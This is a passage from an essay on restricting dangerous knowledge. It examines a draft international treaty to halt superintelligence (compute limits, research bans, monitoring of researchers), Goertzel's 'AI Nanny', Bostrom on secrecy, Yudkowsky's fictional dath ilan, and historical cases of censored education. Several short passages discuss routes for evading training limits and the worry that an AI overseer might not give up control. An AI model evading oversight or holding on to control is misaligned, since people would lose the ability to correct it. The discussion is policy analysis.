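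Much of the treaty deals with computer chips. Developers train an AI model by using an enormous amount of arithmetic to adjust its internal numbers. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building.

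The treaty would also restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or drastically reduce the computing power required
- methods of training AI on scattered computers outside the monitored buildings, or of evading the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

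Chip research is on the list partly to protect the monitoring. A better chip is not dangerous by itself, but it uses less electricity for the same work, so a secret data center would be easier to hide. Any ban that depends on monitoring creates a reason to also ban research that would help people avoid the monitors.

An official body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning researchers may continue under supervision, or "prohibited". Under the draft, member states must not assist prohibited research in any way, including by funding, publishing or teaching it. A state would presumably have to stop a company from using a prohibited training method and a professor from explaining it to her students.

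Research on particular applications would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. The official body could also allow training runs above the limit for purposes such as self-driving cars. For other runs that need permission, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. This would reverse the usual presumption by forbidding new techniques until someone approves them.

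### Why limits on chips would not be enough

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better methods would gradually make the limits on computing power ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two thirds each year.

Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a ninth of the time, or about 80 days. After a little more than four years, training such a model would take only 10²² operations and would not require permission.

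The coalition could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. They would rather restrict what thousands of specialists may study than watch what everyone does at home. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would instead let people study what they like and watch them while they do it.

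Progress can also come in jumps. The "transformer" design behind today's language models saved about two years' worth of computation by itself. A wholly different approach to AI might need so few chips from the start that limits on chips would do little to restrict it.

The estimate of a threefold improvement each year comes from a period when researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. Under the treaty they would have less, so progress might slow considerably even without a research ban. That would weaken the case for a ban but not remove it, because one good idea could still produce as much progress as several average years.

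### Who decides and who is watched

The coalition's highest body would be an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first. Under it, a technical body with a Research Controls division would interpret the boundaries of restricted research and propose changes to them. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could move a boundary immediately. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it.

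An agency in each member state would keep in contact with researchers who work near the forbidden subjects, tell them where the boundaries are, and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor their employment, and place auditors inside organizations that used to do AI research. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. They also mention a gentler precedent, a center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills.

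Whether such monitoring is practical depends on how many people could do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could regularly interview 5,000 people but not ten million, and if somebody found a method that worked on ordinary computers, monitoring only the 5,000 would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice.

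Accidental discoveries present the same difficulty as the biologist's fungus. Suppose a programmer who works on medical scans stumbles on a much better way to train any AI. The draft treaty requires her government to provide a secure channel for reporting the discovery, so that officials can contain it. Her colleagues will never hear about it, even though the treaty permits the work that led to it.

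### How the ban could end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems of AI alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. They would also want strong protection against misuse and agreement among experts that the methods work on a superintelligence. They leave the exact conditions open.

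Lifting the ban would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely. Other treaty members would attend a review conference every three years and could recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, though it would protect a mistaken restriction equally well.

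A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. Before it left, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers.

### Objections to the ban

The most obvious objection is that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree that officials could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor data centers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. This reply depends on the prediction that somebody will otherwise build a superintelligence soon, so it gives a reader who thinks superintelligence is a century away little reason to accept the surveillance.

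Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, objected to an earlier version of the idea, a government ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argued that nobody could write the definition such a ban would need. Search engines, call-center chatbots and video game characters all use AI, and each improvement to them might be a small step toward general intelligence. About a dozen experts had met to devise tests that would distinguish progress toward AGI from narrower work, but reached no definite conclusion.

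The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by counting arithmetic operations, which inspectors can measure without deciding how intelligent a program is. But under its research provisions, someone still has to judge whether a new method would "significantly" increase general abilities. Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude things like spellcheckers.

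Goertzel and Pitt also thought that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, because an AI project is much harder to see from abroad than a nuclear test. Development would stop in countries that obeyed and move to countries that cared less about safety. This objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2012, because leading AI developers use thousands of specialized chips, most of which come from a few factories, and running that many in one building takes a great deal of electricity. But it still applies to a small group working on a new method with ordinary computers, and the research ban exists largely to stop such groups.

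Delay could also make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Once systems can do so, anyone allowed to run one could use it for forbidden research, and inspectors would have to check what every large computer was being used for.

### Slower development and the AI Nanny

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both called for slower AI development in 2026. Slowing a field, unlike closing part of it, still lets students learn the newest methods and researchers try to improve them, although the results arrive later. It also doesn't require anyone to define forbidden ideas or question professors about their lectures.

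A slower pace might not provide enough time. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They prefer a treaty that allows a long halt, which governments can shorten if alignment turns out to be easy. Someone who thinks governments rarely give up powers will prefer to start with a short pause and extend it if necessary.

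Goertzel has proposed a different kind of temporary restraint, an "AI Nanny" that would hold back dangerous technology. It could avoid some of the problems he sees in bans by human governments, since it might detect hidden projects that inspectors would miss and would not have to wait for diplomats to agree.

But somebody would first have to build a powerful general AI, which is what the draft treaty is supposed to prevent. Nobody could guarantee that the Nanny would give up control on time either. Goertzel and Pitt themselves doubt that anyone can be certain how a mind far more intelligent than ours will behave. The Nanny's builders might reduce the danger by making it only slightly more intelligent than people, but it would then be easier to outwit.

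### What it costs to close a field

A field can also be closed without a ban if a few people continue the work and keep the results to themselves, as the atomic Authority would have done with explosives. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines what the world gains and loses when AI developers publish their code and ideas instead.

His main argument for secrecy is that openness makes races closer. Suppose the leading developer has nearly finished a superintelligence and needs six more months to make it safe. It can take those months if its rivals are years behind. But if everyone has published everything, its rivals are probably close behind, and at least one may be willing to skip the safety work. Openness also makes it harder to use a safe design that runs slowly, because a faster and less careful rival would overtake it.

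Secrecy also has drawbacks. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and useful software reaches fewer people. A small group may become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outsiders can't help make a secret project safe or object to its goals. For these reasons Bostrom favors openness about safety methods and a project's goals, even where openness about code might be harmful. He also notes that almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If a superintelligence could greatly reduce the death rate, delaying it by decades would mean that many people now alive would die before they could benefit. He gives this argument much weight only on the view that existing people matter more than future generations.

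The argument about races is weaker under a singleton that has already stopped everyone. Such a singleton has no competitor to keep ahead of, so it needs secrecy only against people who might break the ban. It could publish its safety research, its goals and its reasons for each restriction, and withhold only the details that would help someone build what is banned. Goertzel and Pitt add a practical reason to publish as much as possible, citing a saying among programmers that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. They also distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone.

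### Keeping a ban narrow

Both plans start with a short list and allow officials to extend it. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted its Authority to be free to expand or contract as knowledge changed. The draft treaty would allow later restrictions on brain-inspired AI and other approaches that may someday lead to superintelligence. An authority that could never add to its list would soon be useless, so a ban can stay narrow only if additions are difficult and removals are possible.

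Where possible, a ban should name a material, a machine or a procedure. A miner, an inspector and a judge can all apply the rule "No one but the Authority may mine uranium" in the same way. But "No research that would materially advance toward superintelligence" requires officials to predict where research will lead, and a cautious official will tend to predict danger because he will be blamed if he allows research that causes harm. A rule that ignores motives will also catch harmless people, and the committee dealt with them by issuing licenses.

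A researcher also needs someone to appeal to. Under the draft treaty, she could ask the Research Controls division to clarify or move a boundary, but that division helped draw it. Only states can use the treaty's dispute procedure. An independent panel with access to the secret evidence and the power to overrule the division would give her a better chance.

Under the draft's emergency rule, a hasty restriction expires after 30 days unless the Council confirms it. The same principle could apply to the whole list. If every restriction lapsed after ten years unless both countries renewed it, officials would have to defend each one regularly, and either country could end it by refusing to renew it. This would suit research that may become safe as people learn more, but it would be reckless for a recipe for a germ that could kill billions, since the germ might be as deadly in ten years as it is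 now.

The hardest problem is how to remove the authority. It came up in an online argument about a "singleton-lite", a body that would have sole access to high technology. One critic pointed out that voters can replace a government and amend a constitution, and asked how anyone would dismantle this body and what could counterbalance it. A defender answered that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship, and added that he had only said people could imagine such a body, not that they should create it.

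The defender was right that the singleton-lite need not be a dictatorship, but this doesn't answer the question about counterbalance. An elected world government might lose an election and refuse to leave, and nobody could remove it if it had the only advanced weapons and surveillance.

The draft treaty does better here because its ban on the dangerous technology also applies to its leading members. The Council could dismiss the head of the technical body, and the United States and China would check each other with vetoes and their own intelligence services. The 1946 committee similarly proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles so that no nation gained an advantage. Both plans rely on distrust between powerful states as a safeguard. A singleton would have no such states, so its founders would have to create opposition deliberately, for example by giving regional governments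 their own scientists and the right to inspect the authority's laboratories.

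## Hiding dangerous fields from the public

The atomic plan and the draft treaty both state what they forbid. Anyone who reads the treaty learns that experts think better training methods could bring superintelligence closer, which is a useful hint for someone who wants to build it. Leaving out the reason for a ban might not help, because people can guess it, as some of the physicists do in Bostrom's story about easy nukes. A singleton might therefore hide the ban as well, because people who don't know that a field exists have no reason to look for it.

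The public would also have no chance to object, which makes this the strongest form of restriction. It is described in unusual detail in the fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft treaty was written.

### A world that hides its AI research

Yudkowsky introduced the world of dath ilan in a 2014 April Fools' Day post, in which he claimed to be an average man from a better-run parallel Earth. He later developed it in long stories, most of them co-written. Lorec and gustaf's *Medianworld* calls this kind of setting a "medianworld", which shows what the world would be like if the author were its median person. Yudkowsky and Ravid's *Dath Ilan* describes a planet with a billion people, an average IQ equivalent to 143 on Earth, and a single world government called Governance.

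A group called the Keepers counterbalances Governance. Keepers have much more rigorous training in rationality than other people, and they judge which ideas are too dangerous to spread. When dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard thought of nuclear weapons, she spoke to the Keepers before she told Governance, whereas the real Szilard had no comparable group to tell.

A few generations before the main stories, the highest Keeper concludes that artificial general intelligence could destroy humanity. She tells the nine Legislators at a secret meeting. Together they call the 324 Representatives into a closed emergency session, and she asks for controls on several major technologies, a halt to some of them, and far more electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered allowing. Under her plan, about a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, would pretend to burn out or retire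 and then work on a secret project. The Representatives have to decide without hearing the reason. She says she could in principle explain it, but that doing so would add to the risk until there is some way to stop the explanation from spreading.

By the time of the main stories, the average citizen has never heard that such an AI is possible. The narrator of the 2014 post recalls that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and he realizes only on Earth that his world could have built faster chips. He also notices that nobody at home ever discussed nanotechnology, engineered viruses or machine intelligence.

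The schools still teach some ideas that AI researchers need. Pupils learn that a very intelligent mind could have almost any goal, and that a measure of success tends to become misleading when someone pursues it too hard. Officially, these lessons are about hypothetical aliens and badly run economies. The narrator guesses that the authorities also publicized the theory of agents that can modify themselves, which their secret AI researchers relied on, so that as many people as possible would check it. Doing so would partly answer the objection that outsiders cannot correct a secret project. But people who don't know what the theory is for can't catch any mistakes the researchers make in applying it.

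Dath ilan also hides its entire past, having put away all the old books and mothballed all the old cities. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias*, it did so at great expense and for secret reasons, though posts about dath ilan outside the collaborative stories don't mention this. Some readers think the purpose was to slow the development of AI. Yudkowsky has also imagined worlds that leave science untaught for a different reason, so that people can discover it themselves. Hidden history is useful to a novelist too. Yudkowsky and Ravid point out that characters from dath ilan who land in a badly run world have little idea what to expect and must learn from experience.

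All this is fiction, so it cannot show that the policy would work. But Yudkowsky writes what fans call rational fiction, in which he thinks most of the events would really follow from the premise. In one story, a market gives a 97 percent chance that people frozen at death will eventually live again. A reader who asked him about this says Yudkowsky confirmed that dath ilan would have at least that chance of solving AI alignment. Another reader replied that the story doesn't imply this, since dath ilan might revive its dead without ever building an advanced AI. The claim is also about a planet of very clever people who learn to cooperate from childhood, and Yudkowsky thinks Earth will probably fail to solve alignment.

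### How the Keepers earn trust

Dath ilan makes many of its decisions using prediction markets. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, a dollar if some event happens. If the contract costs 30 cents, the traders collectively think the event has about a 30 percent chance. The Keepers may trade in some of these markets, so when they know that a plan is dangerous but can't say why, they can bet that people will regret it.

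One character remembers a proposal to teach average children more computer science. The Keepers bet that people would later vote that this had been a bad idea. He doesn't know why, but supposes the subject must damage the way some people think. He trusts the Keepers anyway, partly because of their reputation and partly because he can't see how keeping children from computer science would help anyone take over the world.

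A reader who knows about AI can see a possible motive for the secrecy, since a group that kept advanced AI to itself could become powerful enough to rule everyone else. The character cannot assess this motive because the Keepers have hidden the fact that would reveal it. He does concede that things the Keepers bet against mostly don't get done, and that the Keepers could be steering the world this way if they were corrupt.

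Other readers doubt that these are still prediction markets. A market is informative because people who know different things bet against one another. If everyone assumes that the Keepers know best, nobody sensible will bet against them, and the price just reflects the Keepers' opinion. One critic compared the result to a press statement. Defenders largely accept this but think the arrangement works anyway. They say the Keepers' reputation exists so that the Keepers can warn people away from something, and from asking too many questions about it, without giving a reason. One defender suggests that the Keepers also run a private market, where people who know the secrets can bet against each other.

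The public would have trouble checking whether the Keepers deserve this reputation, and even more trouble checking a superhuman ruler. Markets about the effects of a policy normally cancel all bets if nobody adopts the policy, so any warning that stopped a policy would go untested. If the Keepers were sincerely wrong about computer science, the schools would drop the plan, the traders would get their money back, and nobody would discover the mistake. The public could score the Keepers only on other questions, such as next year's harvest, and a good record on harvests wouldn't show that they were right about computers.

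The bets can also leak the secret. Suppose ordinary traders think there is a 10 percent chance that people will regret the computer lessons, and the Keepers push the price up to 80 percent. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 4:1, a 36-fold change. Anyone watching can infer that the Keepers have strong evidence that something about computers is dangerous, which creates the attention hazard that the secrecy was supposed to prevent. One defender replies that stopping a dangerous advance in computing matters more than keeping the secret. Giving up the secret is reasonable in an emergency, but a government that did so often would in effect be issuing announced bans.

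The highest Keeper sent a more desperate signal in her first appeal to the Representatives. After making her case, she killed herself in a way that ruled out revival. Yudkowsky writes that a sensible government would ignore such an act, because rewarding it would encourage other leaders to do the same. The Representatives approved her plan anyway. One reader suggests that they found it easier to believe in a terrible danger than in an insane Keeper. If so, they relied on her character because they had no way to evaluate her argument.

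### Whether anyone would notice

A critic of the setting doubts that a culture of openness could coexist with a conspiracy to hold back technology. The critic argues that in a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so the conspirators would need every chip maker to cooperate, and the public would surely notice. A defender answers that even on Earth, the average person never hears of many important ideas. If intellectuals widely agreed that some subjects were unsuitable for public discussion, the defender adds, even eccentrics might keep quiet about them.

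The number of people involved makes this hard to believe. Suppose "smart" means the top one in a thousand of dath ilan's billion people. A fifth of them is 200,000. If each had a one in a million chance of revealing the secret each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent a year, and there would be about 12 leaks over 60 years. Dath ilan could survive some of these if the people who heard them reported them instead of passing them on. But a plan that relies on this is of little use to a government with less cooperative citizens.

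In *dark ilan*, a comic story set in Yudkowsky's world, Brennan imagines how people might uncover such a secret. Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence, works out that AI is possible. After he reports this, he goes to live in the secret laboratory, where one in ten of the staff made the same discovery on their own. There he notices that the Keepers hide far more than their supposed purpose requires. To hide how quickly computers improve, they would need to hide only perhaps the last century or two of history before the computer, and they have no obvious reason to conceal whether people discovered fire before or after agriculture.

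Vellam has found other gaps. All ships avoid one triangle of the Pacific, some academics quietly disappear, and nobody ever publishes a paper on certain topics. He takes his suspicions to a Keeper. Keepers swear never to lie, but they may mislead people with true statements, so he listens for what she leaves out and notices that she never tells him he is wrong. The secret about AI conceals a bigger one, that the universe is already full of superintelligences.

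Brennan's joke depends on two weaknesses that a real policy of secrecy would also have. A careful person can learn from omissions, and each thing the authorities hide gives that person another omission to study. People who have learned one secret also tend to think they know the truth. Vellam's laboratory colleagues believe they are insiders, so most of them have stopped looking.

### Secrets that would not survive an announcement

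Even if the concealment worked, it might be wrong. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not make the principle behind it public without defeating the action's purpose. He thought that if announcing a plan would make everyone resist it, that must be because the plan threatens everyone with injustice.

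The Keepers' plan may pass Kant's test even though nobody can announce a fake retirement, because dath ilan openly admits that the Keepers handle dangerous ideas. Similarly, a police force can announce that some of its officers wear plain clothes without saying which ones, and hardly anyone considers this unjust. Kant's reasoning condemns secrecy when a government keeps quiet because most people would resist if they knew, but not when most people would approve and a few would use the information to kill. A government that has never asked its people may not know which situation it is in, and will be tempted to assume that most would approve.

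Kant added that passing the test does not prove that a plan is just, since someone with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. A singleton has such power, so it could openly tell its citizens that it will conceal whatever it likes, and the announcement would do nothing to justify the concealment.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, defended some moral secrecy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that an action might be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly, because other people might imitate a public example badly. He thought this opinion might also do harm if it became popular, so utilitarians should keep it fairly quiet too. Dath ilan does something similar when it conceals the existence of the secret project as well as its subject.

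Sidgwick thought these puzzles would disappear in an ideal community of enlightened utilitarians, where nobody would need to worry that others were following different principles. Dath ilan comes fairly close to such a community, since every child learns decision theory, yet it still has secrets. Its Keepers worry about a technology so dangerous that one malicious or careless group could cause a disaster. Better education would help with Sidgwick's concern, that many ordinary people reason badly, but it can only make such groups rarer.

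Bernard Williams called views like Sidgwick's "Government House" utilitarianism, after the official residence of a British colonial governor. On such views, an elite knows the real justification for the rules, and everyone else follows them for other reasons. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams discussed the ideal of a society whose ethical institutions do not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work, and complained that the Government House view gives no weight to this ideal.

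Williams was criticizing people who hide a moral theory, while the Keepers hide facts about technology and apparently share the public's values. So his objection doesn't apply to every official secret. A state that admits it has a formula for nerve gas but refuses to publish it can keep the secret without misleading anyone about itself. Dath ilan has to mislead people, because its secret project works only if they believe that thousands of brilliant colleagues have burned out, and its pupils must believe that their lessons are about aliens. Someone who accepts the case for hiding a dangerous formula could consistently reject both deceptions.

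### Agreeing not to know

The best reply to these critics is that the people of dath ilan agreed to the arrangement as a whole, knowing that dangerous ideas exist and that the Keepers look after them. If they endorse that system, perhaps nobody needs their consent to each secret, and asking for it would require revealing the secret.

People sometimes consent to having information kept from them. A patient in a drug trial may agree not to know whether she is taking the drug or a placebo. But she knows that these are the only two possibilities and roughly how long the trial will last. An independent committee watches for harm, and she can leave at any time. Her consent is meaningful because she knows how much is being hidden from her.

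A citizen of dath ilan knows much less. Someone who agrees that a few experts should conceal dangerous ideas has not obviously agreed to more surveillance, slower progress in computing, or a fifth of the smart people disappearing into a secret laboratory. The Representatives cannot give that consent on citizens' behalf, because they approved the plan without hearing the reason for it. Each group relied on the judgment of a smaller, better-informed one, and only the Keepers and perhaps the Legislators could weigh the evidence.

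Dath ilan is very open about other things. Children who ask how Governance spends its money are given illustrated accounts. But the accounts presumably can't list the secret project under its real name, so even a child who read every page would be mistaken about where the money went. The whole population also rehearses overthrowing the government every year. This is a useful precaution against a tyrant who seizes power openly, but people won't rise up against something they have never heard of.

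General consent would mean more if the public set limits in advance. Voters could cap the budget and staff of secret projects and forbid certain methods, such as lying to the public about a law's purpose. They could also require the authorities to publish each secret once it is no longer dangerous. A singleton could also choose a few hundred citizens at random, tell them the whole secret under the same security rules as the researchers, and let them vote on whether to continue. If nearly all of them approved, that would be some evidence that the public would approve too. These citizens would have to keep the secret for life, and they would need to hear from a well-informed critic as well as from the Keepers.

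### "The Dead Past"

A government could also admit that a restriction exists and hide only the reason for it. Isaac Asimov's story "The Dead Past" (1956) describes how this might fail. Arnold Potterley, a historian of ancient Carthage, wants to use the government's chronoscope, a machine for viewing the past. An official, Thaddeus Araman, refuses without properly explaining why. The government directs research, and scientists are expected to stay within their specialties, so Potterley has no legitimate way to pursue the matter.

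He persuades a young physicist, Jonas Foster, to investigate in secret. Foster has never studied the relevant physics because his university didn't teach it, but he finds a way to build a chronoscope cheaply at home. He becomes determined to publish because, as far as he can tell, the government is suppressing science merely to keep control of it.

Araman explains when he catches them. The chronoscope cannot see back much more than a century, so it is useless for studying Carthage. But the past also includes what happened a second ago, so anyone who owned one could watch anyone else, anywhere, at any time. The government had been trying to protect everybody's privacy. By then it is too late, because Foster's uncle, a science writer, has already sent the design to several publicity outlets.

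A defender of the Keepers could say that Araman's government failed because it hid too little. Everyone knew that the chronoscope existed, so a curious physicist knew that someone could build one. To keep him from knowing, the government would have had to hide both the machine and the physics behind it from the start. It could also have told people more, including the fact that the machine couldn't see as far back as Carthage. Potterley wanted to see Carthage and had no interest in spying on his neighbors, so if Araman had told him this at the beginning, he would have had no reason to recruit Foster.

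## Shaping education to keep a world state stable

The Keepers, and the officials who guard the chronoscope in Asimov's story, fear what people could do with certain facts. A much older argument for restriction is that a government has to control what schools teach because it lasts only while most of its subjects agree about who should rule and how to live. A singleton that accepted this argument might watch history lessons more closely than physics.

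### Plato's censored stories and founding myth

In Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates designs an ideal city. He starts children's education with stories, because he thinks small children are shaped by what they hear first. Mothers and nurses would tell only stories that officials had approved. Poets could not show the gods fighting one another, since the city's soldiers should think it shameful to quarrel with fellow citizens. They also could not make the underworld sound terrible, because a soldier who fears death may prefer defeat to dying.

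In Plato's Republic, Socrates treats truth as secondary when deciding which stories people may hear. He says it would be best to keep quiet about the myth that the god Cronus attacked his own father, even if it were true. If someone had to tell it, only a very few people should hear it, in secret, after sacrificing an animal so expensive that hardly anyone could afford to attend.

The city also needs a founding myth. In it, all the citizens grew inside the earth, so they are brothers and sisters and the land is their mother. The god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The rulers must examine every child, promoting golden children of bronze parents and demoting bronze children of golden parents. An oracle has foretold that the city will fall if a person of iron or bronze ever rules it. People who believed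 this myth would defend one another and accept their own place.

In Plato's Republic, Socrates openly calls his founding myth a lie, and would like even the rulers to believe it. Glaucon thinks the first generation never would, but that their descendants might. The myth would therefore work only on people who had grown up hearing nothing else. A world state could arrange such an upbringing, which would hardly have been possible in a Greek city full of foreign traders.

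Plato restricts argument as well as stories. Even future rulers may not study dialectic, the art of questioning first principles, until they are thirty. Socrates says that younger people enjoy refuting others the way puppies enjoy tearing things, and end up believing nothing they used to believe.

Plato expects his ideal city to fail eventually anyway. The rulers will miscalculate the right time to have children, their less able heirs will neglect education, and the ruling class will split. Censoring the poets does not prevent this, because the rulers themselves make the mistake that starts the decline.

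### Hobbes on dangerous doctrines

Thomas Hobbes wanted the same control without the lie. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war that he blamed largely on what preachers and scholars had taught. In chapter 18 he lists the powers a sovereign needs to keep the peace, including the power to judge which opinions help peace and which threaten it. The sovereign decides who may address crowds and who examines books before printers publish them. Hobbes reasons that people act on their opinions, so a ruler who wants to govern their actions must govern their opinions.

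In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that punishment can't replace teaching. A law against rebellion restrains only people who already think they ought to obey the lawmaker, and everyone else sees punishment as an enemy's attack. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, he considers the reply that an army can force people to obey, and asks what would force the army to obey.

Hobbes thought the teaching would be easy because ordinary people's minds were like "clean paper" unless powerful men or scholars had already scribbled on them. On regular days set aside for instruction, people would learn not to prefer a neighboring country's form of government, not to admire a popular fellow subject more than the sovereign, and not to dispute the sovereign's power. Preachers and lawyers picked up their opinions at university, so he thought reform had to start there. According to *Teaching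 the Leviathan* (Bejan, 2010), this was the only firm policy recommendation in *Leviathan*. Hobbes also hoped that a sovereign would someday have the book taught.

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes claims that this control would never suppress the truth, because a doctrine that threatens peace cannot be true. That may follow for moral doctrines, since he regards moral laws as rules for living in peace. It doesn't follow for astronomy, as he seems to notice later. In chapter 46 he says that the evidence for the earth's motion grows every day, and that the church had no good reason to punish people who suggested it. But he adds that a civil government may punish people for teaching even true philosophy if the law forbids it.

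Hobbes gives evidence against his own position in the same chapter. He complains that the universities followed Aristotle's authority so closely that they taught "Aristotelity" instead of philosophy, and that until recently they had no place for geometry. Letting an authority fix the curriculum had produced ignorance, and his remedy would put a different authority in charge of it.

Hobbes was writing about single states. A world state would have no neighbors whose government its people could prefer, but they could still read about other governments in history books. Hobbes blamed some rebellions on books about ancient Greece and Rome, which taught young men to admire the killers of kings, and he wanted no one to read them in public without a sensible teacher to correct them. The people who later planned for a world government also paid most attention to history.

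### Wells and Russell on one history for the world

The novelist H. G. Wells held history teachers largely responsible for the nationalism that made the First World War possible. *One Great Epic Unfolding* (Osborne, 2014) describes Wells's remedy, a single global history for every school in the world. It would run from the origin of the universe to the present and end with a glimpse of the future. In *The New Teaching of History* (1921), Wells argued that the world was becoming one community while school history had, if anything, grown narrower.

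Wells had already written the kind of history he wanted, *The Outline of History*. James (2008), in *A Prophet Looking Backwards*, says he hoped it would found a world state and end war between nations. History Today's *Historians Reconsidered* calls it a kind of enormous pamphlet, meant to give ordinary people a plain account of all of human history. In the last chapter, Wells predicts that the world state will educate everybody and organize research far better than any country has. He also predicts a vast free literature of criticism, so the common curriculum he wanted in 1920 did not involve censorship.

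His novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) is harsher. After a long war and a plague, an organization of airmen and technicians takes over the world, suppresses the old religions and controls everyone's education. In 2059, after about eighty years, the rulers step down because the people they have educated no longer need them. The imaginary historian who narrates the book largely approves. But nothing in the plan makes the rulers leave, and they have taught everyone the standards for judging when they should.

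The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote about education in a world state both as a reformer and as a satirist, and readers can easily mistake his satire for advice. He made his actual proposals in *Education and the Social Order* (1932). He wanted all countries to teach history the same way, from textbooks written by the League of Nations with an American and a Russian assistant, since neither country was then a member. The books would cover the whole world and emphasize culture over war. Their accounts of wars would make pupils think about the wounded and the homeless as well as the victors. Russell valued the education of an individual above the training of a citizen, but he thought a sense of world citizenship had to come first until a united world was secure, after which individual culture could revive.

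An earlier lecture, *Free Thought and Official Propaganda* (1922), recommended teaching children to distrust what they read. They might follow Napoleon's wars in the official French newspaper, which reported that he won every battle until the Allies arrived outside Paris. Then they would read a British school history and work out how a French one would describe the same wars.

In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), Bertrand Russell warns of an imagined world state run by experts. It trains ordinary children to be docile, punctual and contented. It teaches future rulers to show initiative, but never to question their loyalty to the world state or to their own class. If a clever child of the lower class shows too much sympathy for her old friends, the rulers reluctantly send her to the lethal chamber.

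Bertrand Russell's *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952) describes a future in which psychologists test ways to convince schoolchildren that snow is black. They find that parents get in the way, that indoctrination should start before the age of ten, and that verses set to music work well. Later researchers would calculate the cost per child, and how much less it would cost to convince children that snow is dark gray. Russell expected the government to keep the science of persuasion secret, so that the public would not know where its convictions came from. He meant the passage as a warning, though some people quote it as his plan.

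The shared textbook Russell proposed would make it easier for a world government to do what he warned about, such as teaching that snow is black. His safeguard was to have rivals write the book together, because an American and a Russian would each object to the other's propaganda. A singleton would have no foreign rivals, so it would have to find opposing writers within its own population. Russell's newspaper exercise would also lose its last step, because there would be no foreign school history to compare with the local one.

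### The League of Nations and school textbooks

The League of Nations, the association of states founded after the First World War to prevent another, tried a mild form of what Wells and Russell wanted. In 1924 its Assembly invited teachers to distribute literature about the League's aims. In 1925 its International Committee on Intellectual Co-operation adopted a procedure for revising textbooks, proposed by its member Julio Casares. Under this procedure, national committees took the initiative and could appeal to the international committee if necessary.

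The Swiss writer de Reynold (1938) admitted in *Work of the Twentieth Plenary Session of the Committee* that the procedure "did not produce any great results", though he thought the idea had slowly spread among historians and into some agreements between states. He also reported that the League's advisers on teaching, who had begun by promoting the League, now preferred to study how nations cooperate, partly because intellectuals "instinctively mistrust" anything that resembles propaganda. The committee had started asking for passages in foreign textbooks that could serve as models of objectivity, preferably on controversial subjects. Governments presumably found this kind of praise easier to accept than complaints.

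States could make a more formal commitment by signing the League of Nations' *Declaration Regarding the Teaching of History* (1937). It asked for four things:

- Authorities and textbook authors should give other nations' history as large a place as possible.
- They should emphasize facts that show how nations depend on one another.
- Each government should look for ways, especially in choosing schoolbooks, to put pupils on their guard against claims that might arouse unjust prejudice against other nations.
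- Each country should have a committee of teachers, including history teachers, to study these questions and suggest solutions.

The text describes these steps only as "desirable" and sets no penalty for ignoring them. Nothing in it calls for hiding a fact. It needed two signatures to take effect, and the League of Nations' printed copy has two, from Belgium and the Dominican Republic. More states signed later, and the Cell Foundation's *A Snapshot of Textbook Revision* gives the total as 26 but does not list them.

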